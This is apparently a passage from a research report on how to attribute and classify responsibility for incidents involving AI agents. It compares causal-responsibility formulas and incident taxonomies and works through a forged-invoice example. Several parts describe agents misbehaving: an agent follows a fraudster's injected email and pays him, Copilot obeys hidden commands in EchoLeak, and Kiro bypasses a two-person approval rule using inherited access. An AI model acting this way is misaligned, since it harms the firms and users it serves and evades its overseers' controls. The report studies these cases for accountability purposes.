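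Karnow (1996), in *Liability for Distributed AI*, thought that legal causation would fail for networks of interacting programs, and proposed a registry that works somewhat like insurance. Developers would pay to have their programs certified, at a price that depended on the risk, and the registry would compensate people harmed by a certified program without making them prove who was at fault. But setting those prices would require knowing which programs and permissions tended to cause losses, so somebody would still have to investigate the incidents the registry paid for.

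## Calculating each party's share of responsibility

A registry like Karnow's could use formulas from computer science to calculate each party's contribution to a loss. Several such formulas exist, and most start from a structural causal model, which lists the facts that matter to an outcome and gives a rule for how each fact depends on the others.

### Structural causal models

Each fact in the model is a variable, such as whether an email arrived, and each rule is an equation that calculates one variable's value from the values of others. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) uses the example of a forest fire with three variables: lightning, a dropped match and the fire. If either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, the equation makes the fire happen when at least one of them occurs. If both are needed, the equation makes the fire happen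 only when both occur. The model assumes that background conditions such as oxygen and dry wood are present.

To find out what would have happened otherwise, an analyst uses an intervention, which means setting one variable to a chosen value, ignoring the equation that normally determines it, and recalculating everything that depends on it.

The forest fire example also shows a weakness in the but-for test. Suppose lightning strikes and someone drops a match, and either would have been enough to start the fire. Removing just one of them would not have prevented it, so the test absurdly counts neither as a cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition avoids this by letting the analyst change other facts first, within limits. The lightning counts as a cause because the fire would have depended on it if nobody had dropped the match.

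A simple model of the forged invoice has three factors: the fraudster's email arrived, the agent complied with it, and the firm had no approval step for the payment. The firm loses £3,200 only if all three factors are present; otherwise it loses nothing.

### Degrees of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) turns this definition into a score. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the factor a but-for cause. A factor that is already a but-for cause has k = 0 and scores 1, and a factor that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each winning vote scores 1. If she wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each vote scores 1/6.

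The firm would have kept its money if no one had sent the email, if the agent had not complied with it, or if an approval step had been in place. Each of these three factors therefore scores 1, for a total of 3. A coder who has to enter Human or AI under Entity must choose between factors that this measure ranks equally.

Suppose the firm also has an old program that copies invoices from the mailbox into a nightly payment file. The agent and the program both instruct the bank to pay the fraudster £3,200, and the bank merges the identical instructions and pays once. Either route alone would have caused the loss, so the analyst has to block one before the loss depends on the other. Each route therefore scores 1/2. The agent's compliance and the missing approval step also drop to 1/2, since both belong to the agent's route. The email still scores 1 because both routes depend on it.

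For prevention, k is more useful than the score. Here k = 1 for the agent's compliance, so ignoring the email would have prevented the loss only if the firm had also fixed one other thing. The score is a poor basis for assigning liability, because the same model obeying the same email scores 1 at a firm with one unsafe route and 1/2 at a firm with two. A developer would therefore appear less responsible when its customers were more careless.

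The measure also ignores how large each contribution was. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a porch collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. Both get the same score. They suggest adding weights for such cases and concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

There is some evidence that the measure resembles ordinary judgment. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2017 survey, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. According to the survey, the measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within a group better than a simple counterfactual test did. However, a counting game is very different from a theft through an AI agent, and people's judgments could be unfair even if they are consistent.

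### Shares that add up to one

The Shapley value divides responsibility into shares that add up to the whole. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. To calculate it, the analyst adds the factors one at a time, notes how much each one changes the result, and averages each factor's contribution over every possible order.

With one payment route, the harm occurs only once all three factors are present, so the last factor added gets all the credit. Each factor comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3. The table gives both measures for the two versions of the case.

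| Factor | Degree of responsibility, one route | Shapley value, one route | Degree of responsibility, two routes | Shapley value, two routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's email | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 7/12 |
| Agent's compliance | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Missing approval step | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Old payment program | – | – | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2½ | 1 |

The email's share rises from 1/3 to 7/12 when the firm has a second unsafe route, even though the fraudster has done nothing more. The old program's share is three times that of the agent's compliance because the program can cause a loss with only the email, while the agent's compliance also requires the approval step to be missing.

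In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. They require that the members' shares add up to the group's total and don't depend on what the members are called. They also require that if a member adds more to the blame of every possible subgroup in one situation than in another, that member's share is at least as large in the first. Young (1985) proved that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions.

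Friedenberg and Halpern start with the group's blame because individual scores may not reflect a shared failure. In their example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so they all do, and the fish die out. Nobody thought his own restraint would make a difference, so everyone's individual blame is close to zero. The group's blame instead depends on what the fishermen could have done together, such as agreeing on fines, and how hard that would have been. It is high if coordination was easy and low if, say, no two of them shared a language.

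Some people doubt that blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite a philosopher who compared group wrongdoing to a stew, whose flavor comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient has its own share. The three joint causes of the theft are somewhat similar, because the figure of 1/3 comes from a decision to treat them alike, and examining the theft more closely could not have revealed it. Friedenberg and Halpern's method also allows each party only one action, which seriously limits its use for agents that take hundreds of steps.

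### What the operator believed

So far the scores depend only on what happened. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what a party believed before acting. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the rest have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

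Suppose the firm's IT department thought there was a 5% chance that someone would send such an email, and was sure that the agent would obey it. With one payment route, its degree of blame for leaving out the approval step is:

(0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 0) = 0.05

If the department also knew about the old program, its degree of blame for leaving out the step falls to 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025. The degree of blame also depends on how long the department expected to run the agent. A 5% chance each month, independent from one month to the next, becomes a 46% chance over a year, so the same belief gives a degree of blame of 0.05 for one month or 0.46 for a year.

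A department that had never considered malicious emails would have a degree of blame of 0, so it would benefit from not having thought about the risk. Chockler and Halpern therefore let the analyst use the beliefs a party should have had, as with a doctor who didn't know about a drug's well-documented side effects. If a competent IT department would have put the chance at 60%, the degree of blame is 0.6. This seems the right standard for an operator, but most of the argument would then be about whether 60% was the right figure, which the formula can't determine. The analyst could also use what the department believed after the theft, when it knew that the email had arrived and the agent had obeyed, but that would judge the department with hindsight and give a degree of blame of 1.

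A later definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which Friedenberg and Halpern restate, also accounts for the cost of prevention. It multiplies the reduction in risk by (N − extra cost)/N, where a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. If an approval step would have removed the 5% risk for £2,000 a year, the department's blameworthiness is 0.04 with N at £10,000 and 0.025 with N at £4,000. The analyst chooses N to suit the situation, but it has to be larger than the cost of any available option.

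### The responsibility tensor

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a scheme for AI agents. They define a party's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if the party's relevant decisions were removed or neutralized. They then ask whether a reasonably informed actor in that party's role should have foreseen the harm. If so, the party's share of responsibility is proportional to its causal contribution. Otherwise, its share is zero. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or monitoring, so the shares add up to 1.

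The responsibility tensor is a three-axis table of parties, harms, and dimensions of responsibility such as law, ethics and professional practice. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 1. A party's overall share of responsibility for a harm is a weighted average of its numbers across the dimensions, and the people governing each deployment choose the weights. Hu and colleagues argue that recording the weights makes disagreements about values visible, so people can contest them.

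In the invoice case with one route, the developer and the IT department each have a causal contribution of 1. If both should have foreseen the theft, they get equal shares. But the definitions don't determine the size of those shares. They allow 0.5 each, or 0.3 each with 0.4 left for institutions. The fraudster has no obvious place in the table, which mainly lists parties who develop, deploy or maintain the system's components. Foreseeability is also all or nothing, so a harm that the department should have thought 5% likely could count as much as one it should have thought certain.

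The second payment route causes a worse problem if different companies maintain the agent and the old program. Neutralizing only one of them leaves the loss certain, so both companies have a causal contribution of zero and neither gets any responsibility. The lightning and match example has the same problem, and Chockler and Halpern's measure handles such cases better.

Hu and colleagues ran experiments on predicting failures, but did not test how to divide responsibility for them. They trained monitors to read an unfinished agent run and predict whether the task was about to fail, which could help someone stop the run in time. On four benchmarks, the monitors did much better than chance and better than a language model without special training. In web-browsing tasks, for example, one warning sign was a badly aimed search about a quarter of the way through. The paper attributes that sign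 to the developer of the agent's search skill, who had not specified what to search, but the experiment didn't test this interpretation. The paper fills in the tensor for this example only in words.

### Attribution when prevention might fail

Parties often can't be sure of preventing a harm. Mu and Najib (2026) build this uncertainty into the Shapley value in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*. For each group of parties, they hold the group's behavior fixed, assume everyone else does their best to prevent the harm, and calculate the probability that it happens anyway. They then divide responsibility according to how much each party raises that probability.

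In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have failed to stop the first car 20% of the time and the second 60% of the time.

| Cars that behave as they did | Chance of a crash if the others brake |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The first car's degree of responsibility is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

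½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The two shares total 0.88 because there was a 12% chance of a crash even if both cars had braked, and nobody is responsible for that part. The first car bears more responsibility because it was more likely to stop.

The method also applies to the forged invoice if the analyst takes the email as given. Suppose that better training would have reduced the chance of the agent obeying the email from 100% to 2%, and that a clerk checking payments would have missed the fraud 10% of the time. The developer's degree of responsibility is then about 0.54 and the IT department's about 0.46. As with the cars, the party with the more reliable remedy gets the larger share.

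That is reasonable if each party's abilities are fixed. But the second car gets a low score because it stops badly on snow, and that may be the result of someone's choice of tires. Likewise, a developer that never looked for a way to resist malicious emails might seem less responsible than one that found a way and didn't use it.

Mu and Najib prove that the shares add up to the avoidable part of the harm, that parties with identical contributions get equal shares, and that a party that contributes nothing gets zero. They give worked examples but report no experiments. An investigator would have to estimate the probabilities, perhaps by rerunning the agent many times with and without each safeguard.

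### Choosing the variables

All of these results depend on which facts the analyst puts in the model. Halpern and Hitchcock consider the equations objective, since the world determines what happens when someone changes a variable, but they regard the choice of variables as partly subjective. After a serious traffic accident, an engineer might blame the road's design, an educator might blame poor driver training, and a sociologist might blame the pub where the driver got drunk. Each could build a correct model that supports their own answer.

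Suppose the analyst of the forged invoice case splits the IT department's part into two factors, the lack of an approval step and a payment service that accepted any account number, both of which were necessary for the theft. Every factor still scores 1 under Chockler and Halpern's measure. But the Shapley value now divides the loss four ways, so the department's combined share rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and the share for the agent's compliance falls to 1/4. That smaller share would give the developer good reason to prefer the longer list.

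Timing can change the scores too. Suppose the old program runs a day after the agent and skips any invoice that the firm has already paid. A model that omits this detail gives each route 1/2. If the analyst adds variables that record which payment went through, the program scores 0 because it never paid anything. The agent's route scores 1, or 1/2 if the analyst excludes the odd case where the program finds an unpaid invoice and fails to pay it. The more detailed model describes the theft more accurately, but someone who used it to decide what to fix would leave the program alone, and the program would pay out £3,200 the next day.

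Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, finds that this instability is limited. Under suitable assumptions about what is normal, adding a variable can turn a cause into a non-cause, but adding more variables can't turn it back into a cause. An analyst could still stop adding variables when the model gives a convenient result.

### Omissions without end

The theft depended on many omissions besides the missing approval step. The clerk didn't phone the supplier, the bank didn't compare the name with the account number, and the mail filter didn't block the message. If one of these checks would have stopped the theft, its absence also scores 1. Adding seven such omissions to the three original factors would reduce the Shapley value of each original factor, including the fraudster's email, from 1/3 to 1/10.

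Halpern and Hitchcock propose limiting the list by considering only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. If someone leaves work at the usual time and gets home late because of unusually heavy traffic, people blame the traffic, although leaving ten minutes earlier would also have got them home on time. This rule excludes the clerk's failure to phone every supplier about every invoice, because hardly any clerk makes all those calls.

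But "normal" can mean what usually happens or what people ought to do, as Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge. If most firms let their agents pay new accounts without approval, the lack of approval is statistically normal and might not be listed as a cause. Each firm would then bear less responsibility as more firms neglected the precaution. Defining normal by a written standard of care would be safer for an incident database, although someone would first have to write one for agents.

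### What the logs have to contain

Even with an agreed model, investigators need to know who did what. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures of how well they can establish this from a log. Both use the responsibility chain behind each action, which runs from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started it. Attribution Completeness is the fraction of relevant actions for which investigators can recover the entire chain. Attribution Chain Depth is the average number of links they can recover, counting back from the action and stopping at the first gap.

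Suppose the wholesale firm's agents take ten relevant actions, each with a chain of four links: the payment service, the paying agent, the agent that gave it the task, and the clerk. In one log, six chains are complete, three stop at the paying agent, and one stops at the payment service.

- Attribution Completeness is 6/10 = 0.6.
- Attribution Chain Depth is (6 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 1)/10 = 3.1.

A second log records the first three links of all ten chains but never the clerk. Its depth is 3.0, almost the same as the first log's, but its completeness is 0. Investigators could use it to find the faulty handoff between the agents, but couldn't tell who had requested any of the payments.

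A method could score perfectly on both measures and still miss much of what caused the theft. The chain follows the delegation from the clerk to the payment service, so it omits the fraudster, who delegated nothing to the firm's agents through it, and a missing approval step. For harms with joint causes, Nian and colleagues suggest replacing the chain with a map of which component influenced which. This would suit a forged email better, provided the log recorded what the agent had read before it paid.

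Their tests suggest that better logging would add little delay. They tried a checkpoint that examines each tool call before it runs and writes a record that nobody can alter without detection. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model often takes seconds to respond. However, the checkpoint reliably captured only the immediate executor and its session. It recovered only part of the chain above them, which an investigator would need to trace the action from the payment service back to the clerk.

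Nian and colleagues also report 617 security findings from a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, 64% of which involved tools that accepted unchecked input from a model. These findings suggest weak foundations for reliable logs, but they don't measure attribution directly. The same group developed the scanner, the checkpoint and the recovery method, and it has not yet completed a full audit of any deployed system.

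The recovery method is for cases where the logs are gone. It hides a statistical signal in the words each agent produces, so that an investigator with the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text units correctly. In a harder test, with every agent's identity removed, accuracy fell to between 22% and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The signal has to be in place before the incident, and it identifies only the agents that wrote the text. It cannot show who removed the approval step if the firm never recorded that.

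## Classifications that record a chain of causes

Investigators who trace the stolen £3,200 back to the clerk still need somewhere to record the other causes: the fraudster's email, the model's response to it, and the permissions the IT department chose. Several classifications allow more than one cause to be recorded. This approach is much older than AI agents, and its best-known versions come from accident investigation.

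### From air accidents to AI agents

The aviation industry uses the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Shappell and Wiegmann published in 2000. Investigators start at the lowest of its four levels with an unsafe act, such as a pilot's slip, and work upward through the conditions that preceded it, the supervision of the flight and the practices of the organization. At the wholesale firm, the unsafe act would be the payment to an unmatched account, the precondition would be a mailbox that anyone can write to, and the poor supervision would be the £5,000 limit. An organizational influence might be that nobody at the firm reviews what its software is allowed to do.

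Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that investigators miss too much when they look for a chain of failures. In her systems approach, accidents often happen because parts that work as designed interact in ways that nobody constrained. Investigators examine who or what was supposed to keep the process within safe limits, and what information they had. This approach suits the firm's chain of three agents. Every agent followed its rule correctly, so an investigator looking for a failed part would find none. An investigator using Leveson's approach would notice that nothing kept unchecked account numbers out of the supplier register.

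Ezell and colleagues draw on both traditions. They divide the causes of an agent incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and list the records investigators need to identify each kind of cause. The table applies their scheme to the forged invoice.

| Type of cause | What it covers | In the forged invoice | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training data and methods, standing instructions, the program around the model | Training left the model willing to obey some text in emails | The developer's documentation and change logs, the standing instructions |
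| Contextual factor | The task, the tools and the information the agent encounters | The fraudster's text, and a payment service that accepts any account number | The user's request, the email itself, details of each tool and its permissions |
| Cognitive error | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The agent accepted the fraudster's claim and paid him | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

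Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm, and Ezell and colleagues attribute them to the other two types of factor. They use the term for visible flaws in an agent's behavior, without assuming that it thinks as a person does. Distinguishing between kinds of cognitive error can still be useful. The accounts agent looked up the sixth supplier and retrieved the correct account number, so it observed the mismatch, but it failed either to understand that the email was untrustworthy or to choose a sensible response.

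Investigators often can't tell such errors apart using only public information. When Ezell and colleagues applied their scheme to EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, they could identify the malicious email and the lack of effective filtering. They could not determine whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. They would need to see the model's reasoning to find out, and they caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its actions.

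The scheme covers organizational causes less well than HFACS does. Investigators would list the accounts agent's excessive access as a contextual factor, but no field requires them to record who granted it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, urges insurers to push for incident reports that cover all three types of cause. It also recommends studying the organizational decisions behind a technical failure, as aviation investigators almost always do. An investigation of the accounts agent would then cover the IT department's role.

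### Seven dimensions and a pathway

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions. One dimension, entity, includes the value "combination of humans and AI". This is clearer than the MIT scheme's "Other", which also covers vague descriptions.

| Dimension | Values | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Intentional or unintentional | Intentional for the fraudster only |
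| Competency | The AI succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful | Fails |
| Entity | Humans, AI, or a combination | Combination |
| Polarity | One agent or several | One |
| Linearity | A direct path to harm, or one with feedback and cascades | Direct |
| Reach | Harm stays with those involved, or spreads to others | Stays with the firm |
| Order | An immediate effect, or a consequence of an earlier effect | Immediate |

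Chin matches each value to measures for managing the risk. For intentional harm, these include checking customers' identities and strengthening cybersecurity. For harm caused by a combination of humans and AI, Chin lists only frameworks for human-AI collaboration, which would give the wholesale firm little guidance. The label records that both people and software contributed, but not what each of them did.

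Chin's pathway diagrams add some of that detail. Each begins with a hazard, which leads to an event and then a consequence. In the biological weapons example, the hazard is a model with relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For the accounts agent, the hazard would be its ability to pay any account, the event would be the payment to the fraudster, and the consequence would be the loss of £3,200. A flowchart shows the steps in between so that people can look for a measure to interrupt each one.

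Chin acknowledges that the choice of hazard is partly subjective. An analyst could just as well start the invoice case with the fraudster's email. Chin developed the method by reasoning about six kinds of catastrophe, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Chin compares each with a historical precedent but does not test whether investigators would draw the same pathway for a real incident.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for reviewing failures of AI in hospitals: trigger, mechanism, clinical pathway and corrective action, which someone has to carry out. An incident database could easily adopt the last step, and its users could then see which records had led to a change. The paper describes its categories as provisional and suggests that early programs begin with open notes on each case.

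### Starting with accountability

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies harms to whole societies by who was accountable for the technology and what they expected. The method resembles fault tree analysis, in which engineers divide every way a system could fail into branches. An analyst answers the questions below in order and stops at the first "no".

| Question about the AI's creators | Classification if the answer is no |
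|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for the technology? | Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did they expect it to have a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | Willful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Criminal weaponization |

If every answer is yes, the harm is state weaponization. "Willful indifference" covers a company that foresees serious harm and goes ahead for profit, so this taxonomy has a category for recklessness, which is missing under Intent in the MIT scheme.

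Critch and Russell criticize Yampolskiy's earlier table for assuming that a system's creators share one intention. When several AI systems with different goals interact, there may be no creator's intent to record. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies together wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage.

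Every case fits somewhere in the tree, but Critch and Russell point out that this doesn't make a classification useful. Sorting harms by whether the day of the month was a prime number would also cover every case. Their tree is least informative when many parties contribute to a harm, because the analyst stops at "diffusion of responsibility" without recording what each party expected. The questions also concern creators, so an analyst who applied them to the forged invoice would have nowhere to record the role of the operator or the fraudster.

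*CSETv0*, an early scheme in the AI Incident Database, let annotators list up to three parties responsible for a system. A party was responsible if it had operational control over the system or over those who did. An incident was "deliberate or expected" if the system had behaved more or less as at least one responsible party expected, so annotators did not have to choose a single party when judging intent. Of 100 incidents, annotators classified 72 as accidents, four as deliberate or expected, and 24 as unclear.

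That rule would help with an agent that harasses customers, since annotators could consider the developer and the operator together. It would fail for the forged invoice, because the fraudster never had operational control of the accounts agent. He wouldn't appear on the list, and his theft would probably count as an accident.

### Separating source, behavior and harm

Lists of agent risks often mix causes with results. Many present prompt injection, which is a cause, and unauthorized access, which is a result, as alternatives. *Agent DoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, separates three dimensions: the source of the risk, the way the agent fails, and the real-world harm. The forged invoice would get one label for each, such as indirect prompt injection, an unconfirmed action and financial harm.

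The laboratory trained small language models, also called AgentDoG, to assign these labels to records of agents' runs. It tested them on 250 unsafe runs from a benchmark of 500. The table shows the accuracy of one AgentDoG model and the best score by any of five general-purpose models. The last column is calculated from the number of categories, which the benchmark covers roughly evenly.

| Dimension | Categories | AgentDoG (4 billion parameters) | Best general-purpose model | Random guess |
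|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | 8 | 82.0% | 41.6% | about 13% |
| Failure mode | 14 | 32.4% | 22.4% | about 7% |
| Harm | 10 | 58.4% | 38.0% | 10% |

A similar AgentDoG model correctly judged whether a run was safe 92.8% of the time, so detecting unsafe runs was much easier than explaining them. The failure modes probably overlap too much for a single label. For example, the payment to the fraudster could be an unconfirmed action, flawed reasoning or improper use of a tool, and a model that chose the "wrong" label would still have understood most of what happened.

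These scores come from artificial cases. For both training and testing, the laboratory chose a label on each dimension and then had language models write a run to match. Real incidents may have several sources. AgentDoG also had an advantage over the general-purpose models because it had learned from the same kind of material, although the test runs used different tools. The reference labels are uncertain too, because four language models voted on them. People reviewed every run on which the models disagreed about safety, but only a fifth of the others.

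AgentDoG can also look for the step that led to an action, by measuring how much each step raises the action's probability. In one example, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The agent finds three contacts with that name, assumes the user means a coworker, and sends the money. AgentDoG ranked that assumption among the three most influential steps. The model it was built from instead selected the message confirming the transfer, which can't explain the choice of recipient. An investigator of the invoice payment would want similar information, though the evidence for this method consists of a few case studies.

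### What people could see, stop and undo

Another taxonomy is based on real incidents. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched two public databases with 3,754 records and found 950 candidate incidents after removing duplicates. They kept the 695 that involved an agent, caused actual harm, and arose in an interaction with people.

Two of the researchers described what had gone wrong in 200 of these cases and grouped the descriptions into 12 failure modes, which they revised over more than 16 rounds. The modes belong to three stages: during the interaction, after something goes wrong, and over time. "Boundary violation", the most common, means an agent did more than the user understood they had delegated. "No timely intervention" means someone could see the failure but had no chance to stop it.

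Coders could assign several modes to one incident, and they made 1,142 assignments in total, or about 1.6 per incident. Two researchers separately coded 139 incidents, with kappa scores from 0.74 to 0.93 across the modes. This is the best evidence among these schemes that coders can record more than one failure per incident and still agree. But the two researchers had written the definitions themselves, so other coders might agree less. They also coded types of failure, which may be easier than deciding who contributed to each failure.

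Wang and colleagues conclude that how people deploy an agent affects what users can see, stop and undo, whichever model it runs on. In one incident, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. In another, an agent testing a gym's booking system removed a person from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. That person had never dealt with the agent or its user.

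All 12 modes occurred at both low and high autonomy, but 54 of the 60 cases of "no timely intervention" involved high autonomy. The counts cover published reports, so they don't measure how often agents fail. The researchers checked 280 records outside the candidate list and found 23 more relevant incidents, which suggests that the search missed over 200 in total. None of the 23 needed a new failure mode. The definition of an agent was broad, and about two-thirds of the incidents involved low autonomy, such as conversations with chatbots.

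According to Wang and colleagues, neither database records the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, whether a checkpoint existed, or whether anyone could undo the result. These gaps matter for the invoice payment because the clerk couldn't see the account number and the firm may not have been able to reverse the transfer. However, the taxonomy describes the breakdown between the agent and the people around it, so a coder could record that the clerk had no chance to intervene but not mention the fraudster or the person who set the limit.

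### A link-by-link record

Each of these schemes includes something the others omit. This report proposes combining them in a link-by-link record, which gives every contribution to an incident its own entry with seven fields. Nobody has tested this proposal. Here is the entry for the IT department's part in the forged invoice case.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Party | The wholesale firm's IT department, as operator |
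| What it did or omitted | Let the agent read a mailbox open to anyone and pay any account up to £5,000 without approval |
| Whose goal it served | The firm's, to pay suppliers with less work |
| What it knew or could have known | Could have known that some invoices carry false account numbers; no evidence that it considered this |
| What authority it had | Control over the agent's tools and spending limit |
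| Whether it could have stopped the harm | Yes, by requiring approval for accounts not in the register |
| When | During setup, before the invoice arrived |

The fraudster, the clerk, the developer and the agent would each have an entry. The agent's entry would record a change of goal, because the agent serves only the clerk until it reads the email and then serves the fraudster as well. What the agent "knew" means only what was in its input and what its output took into account. The entry should also name the model's version and the people who could change the model, because the agent can't act on an investigator's findings.

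Philosophers' accounts of the problem of many hands are one reason to list several parties, but the entries don't assign blame or calculate each party's share of it. The clerk is listed because her request set the goal, even though she probably did nothing wrong. Someone who wants to calculate a party's degree of responsibility could start from the record.

Coders would need a rule for when to stop adding causes. They could list every known act without which the harm would not have happened as it did, but list an omission only if a written standard or the party's own procedures required the missing step. This would exclude most cases where someone could have made a phone call but didn't. A weakness of this rule is that a coder can often describe an omission as an act. For example, "did not require approval" and "allowed payments without approval" describe the same decision.

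Each entry should also indicate how certain it is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes a taxonomy of technical failures, already hosted by the AI Incident Database, that marks every label as "known" or "potential". A record of each link in a causal chain would also need "unknown", so that readers could distinguish a party known to have no authority from one whose authority had not been established.

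### What the record would cost

More fields give coders more to disagree about. Suppose two coders agree on any one field 90% of the time, independently of the others. They would match on all three categories of the Causal Taxonomy 73% of the time, but on all seven fields of one entry only 48% of the time. For a record with five entries, they would match on every field less than 3% of the time. Researchers could use a less strict standard and measure agreement field by field, but the coders would still have to agree on which contributions to list.

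Even a small number of causal categories can be hard to apply. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 487 agent-related events and assigns each event one of four causal roles, such as "agent acted" or "human acted on output". It flags the role as debatable in 113 cases (23%). Its data can't show how often independent coders would agree, because the second reviewer could see the first one's labels.

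A longer scheme can still be easy to use. La Malfa and colleagues built a taxonomy of workplace agent risks with 15 categories and 44 subcategories, and 26 workers found it easier to use than two other taxonomies. But workers who find a scheme easy to use can still disagree about which category applies, and this taxonomy doesn't require them to reconstruct a sequence of events.

Missing information may be a bigger problem than disagreement. Kumar and colleagues couldn't establish which tools the agent had access to in any of their 487 records, and they had too little information about agents' authority to analyze it. In 390 of the records, the sources contained no information on whether a safeguard had worked. For most incidents that reach the public, coders would therefore have to enter "unknown" for some of the fields that matter most for prevention.

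Companies hold much of the missing information in confidential logs. These may contain customers' private messages, and developers treat many details of their systems as trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller versions on request. But the logs may no longer exist by the time investigators ask for them. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and it had agreed with some customers to store nothing. If an agent acts in June on a false note it saved in April, the log of the April run could be gone.

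Companies may also hesitate to fill in the field on whether they could have stopped the harm, because a victim's lawyer could use the answer against them. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability already discourages full reporting.

Trends would be harder to measure because the number of entries depends on how thoroughly someone investigated. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in would produce many entries for OpenAI, while a company that published two sentences about a similar incident might get one. A chart of contributions by company would then make more open companies look worse. Researchers could avoid this by counting incidents instead of entries, but they would need a way to reduce each record to a single code.

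### Collapsing a record into the old values

Doctors and statisticians solve a similar problem with death certificates. A doctor lists the immediate cause of death and the conditions that led to it, and statisticians apply international rules to select one underlying cause. An incident database could keep the whole record and use a published rule to derive one value each for Entity, Intent and Timing.

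All three values should come from the same entry. If a coder took Entity from the last actor and Intent from whoever expected the harm, the forged invoice would be coded as AI, Intentional and Post-deployment. A reader would think the agent had planned the theft, which isn't true of any entry in the record. The table shows the results of two rules that avoid this, and of a stricter rule that uses every entry.

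| Rule | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the last actor before the harm | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| Use a party that expected the harm, or the last actor if nobody did | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment |
| Use a value only if every entry shares it, and otherwise Other | Other | Other | Other |

The last-actor rule suits counting how often agents take the final step, and the second rule suits counting deliberate harm. The strictest rule would classify nearly every agent incident as Other. Timing becomes Other in this case because the developer trained the model before release and the theft happened afterward.

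With the full record, researchers can apply several rules and publish the range of results. Kumar and colleagues did something similar. They found that 33% of the events in which an agent acted had caused real harm, but the share ranged from 27% to 42% depending on how they reassigned debatable cases.

Researchers can't make this kind of check from the original labels, because coders recorded only the values they chose. Slattery and colleagues found that 68% of the risks involving disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale shared one combination of Entity and Intent values, but no combination covered more than 32% of multi-agent risks. Multi-agent risks may have more varied causes, or coders may have chosen different links in similar chains of events. Researchers would have to return to the original descriptions to find out.

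If a database adopted the new record, its older incidents would still have only the old labels. The database could code a sample of them both ways to help researchers tell a real change in incidents from a change in method.

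## How old and new classifications handle five documented incidents

The forged invoice helped shape the link-by-link record, so the record should classify it well. A fairer comparison uses five incidents from July 2025 to June 2026 that played no part in the record's design. In two of them, coding agents deleted companies' databases. The others are a flaw that let an email redirect a research agent, an espionage campaign, and a break-in at an Australian Medicare portal. A hypothetical fraud with a faked video is included as a control because the older categories should classify it well.

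All the codings are this report's own, and no second coder has checked them. The report also proposed one of the three schemes it compares, which is a good reason not to read much into small differences between the scores. The Causal Taxonomy codings follow the wording of the published accounts, as the AI Risk Repository's codings do. A question mark after a value means at least one other value is about as defensible.

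### Two deleted databases

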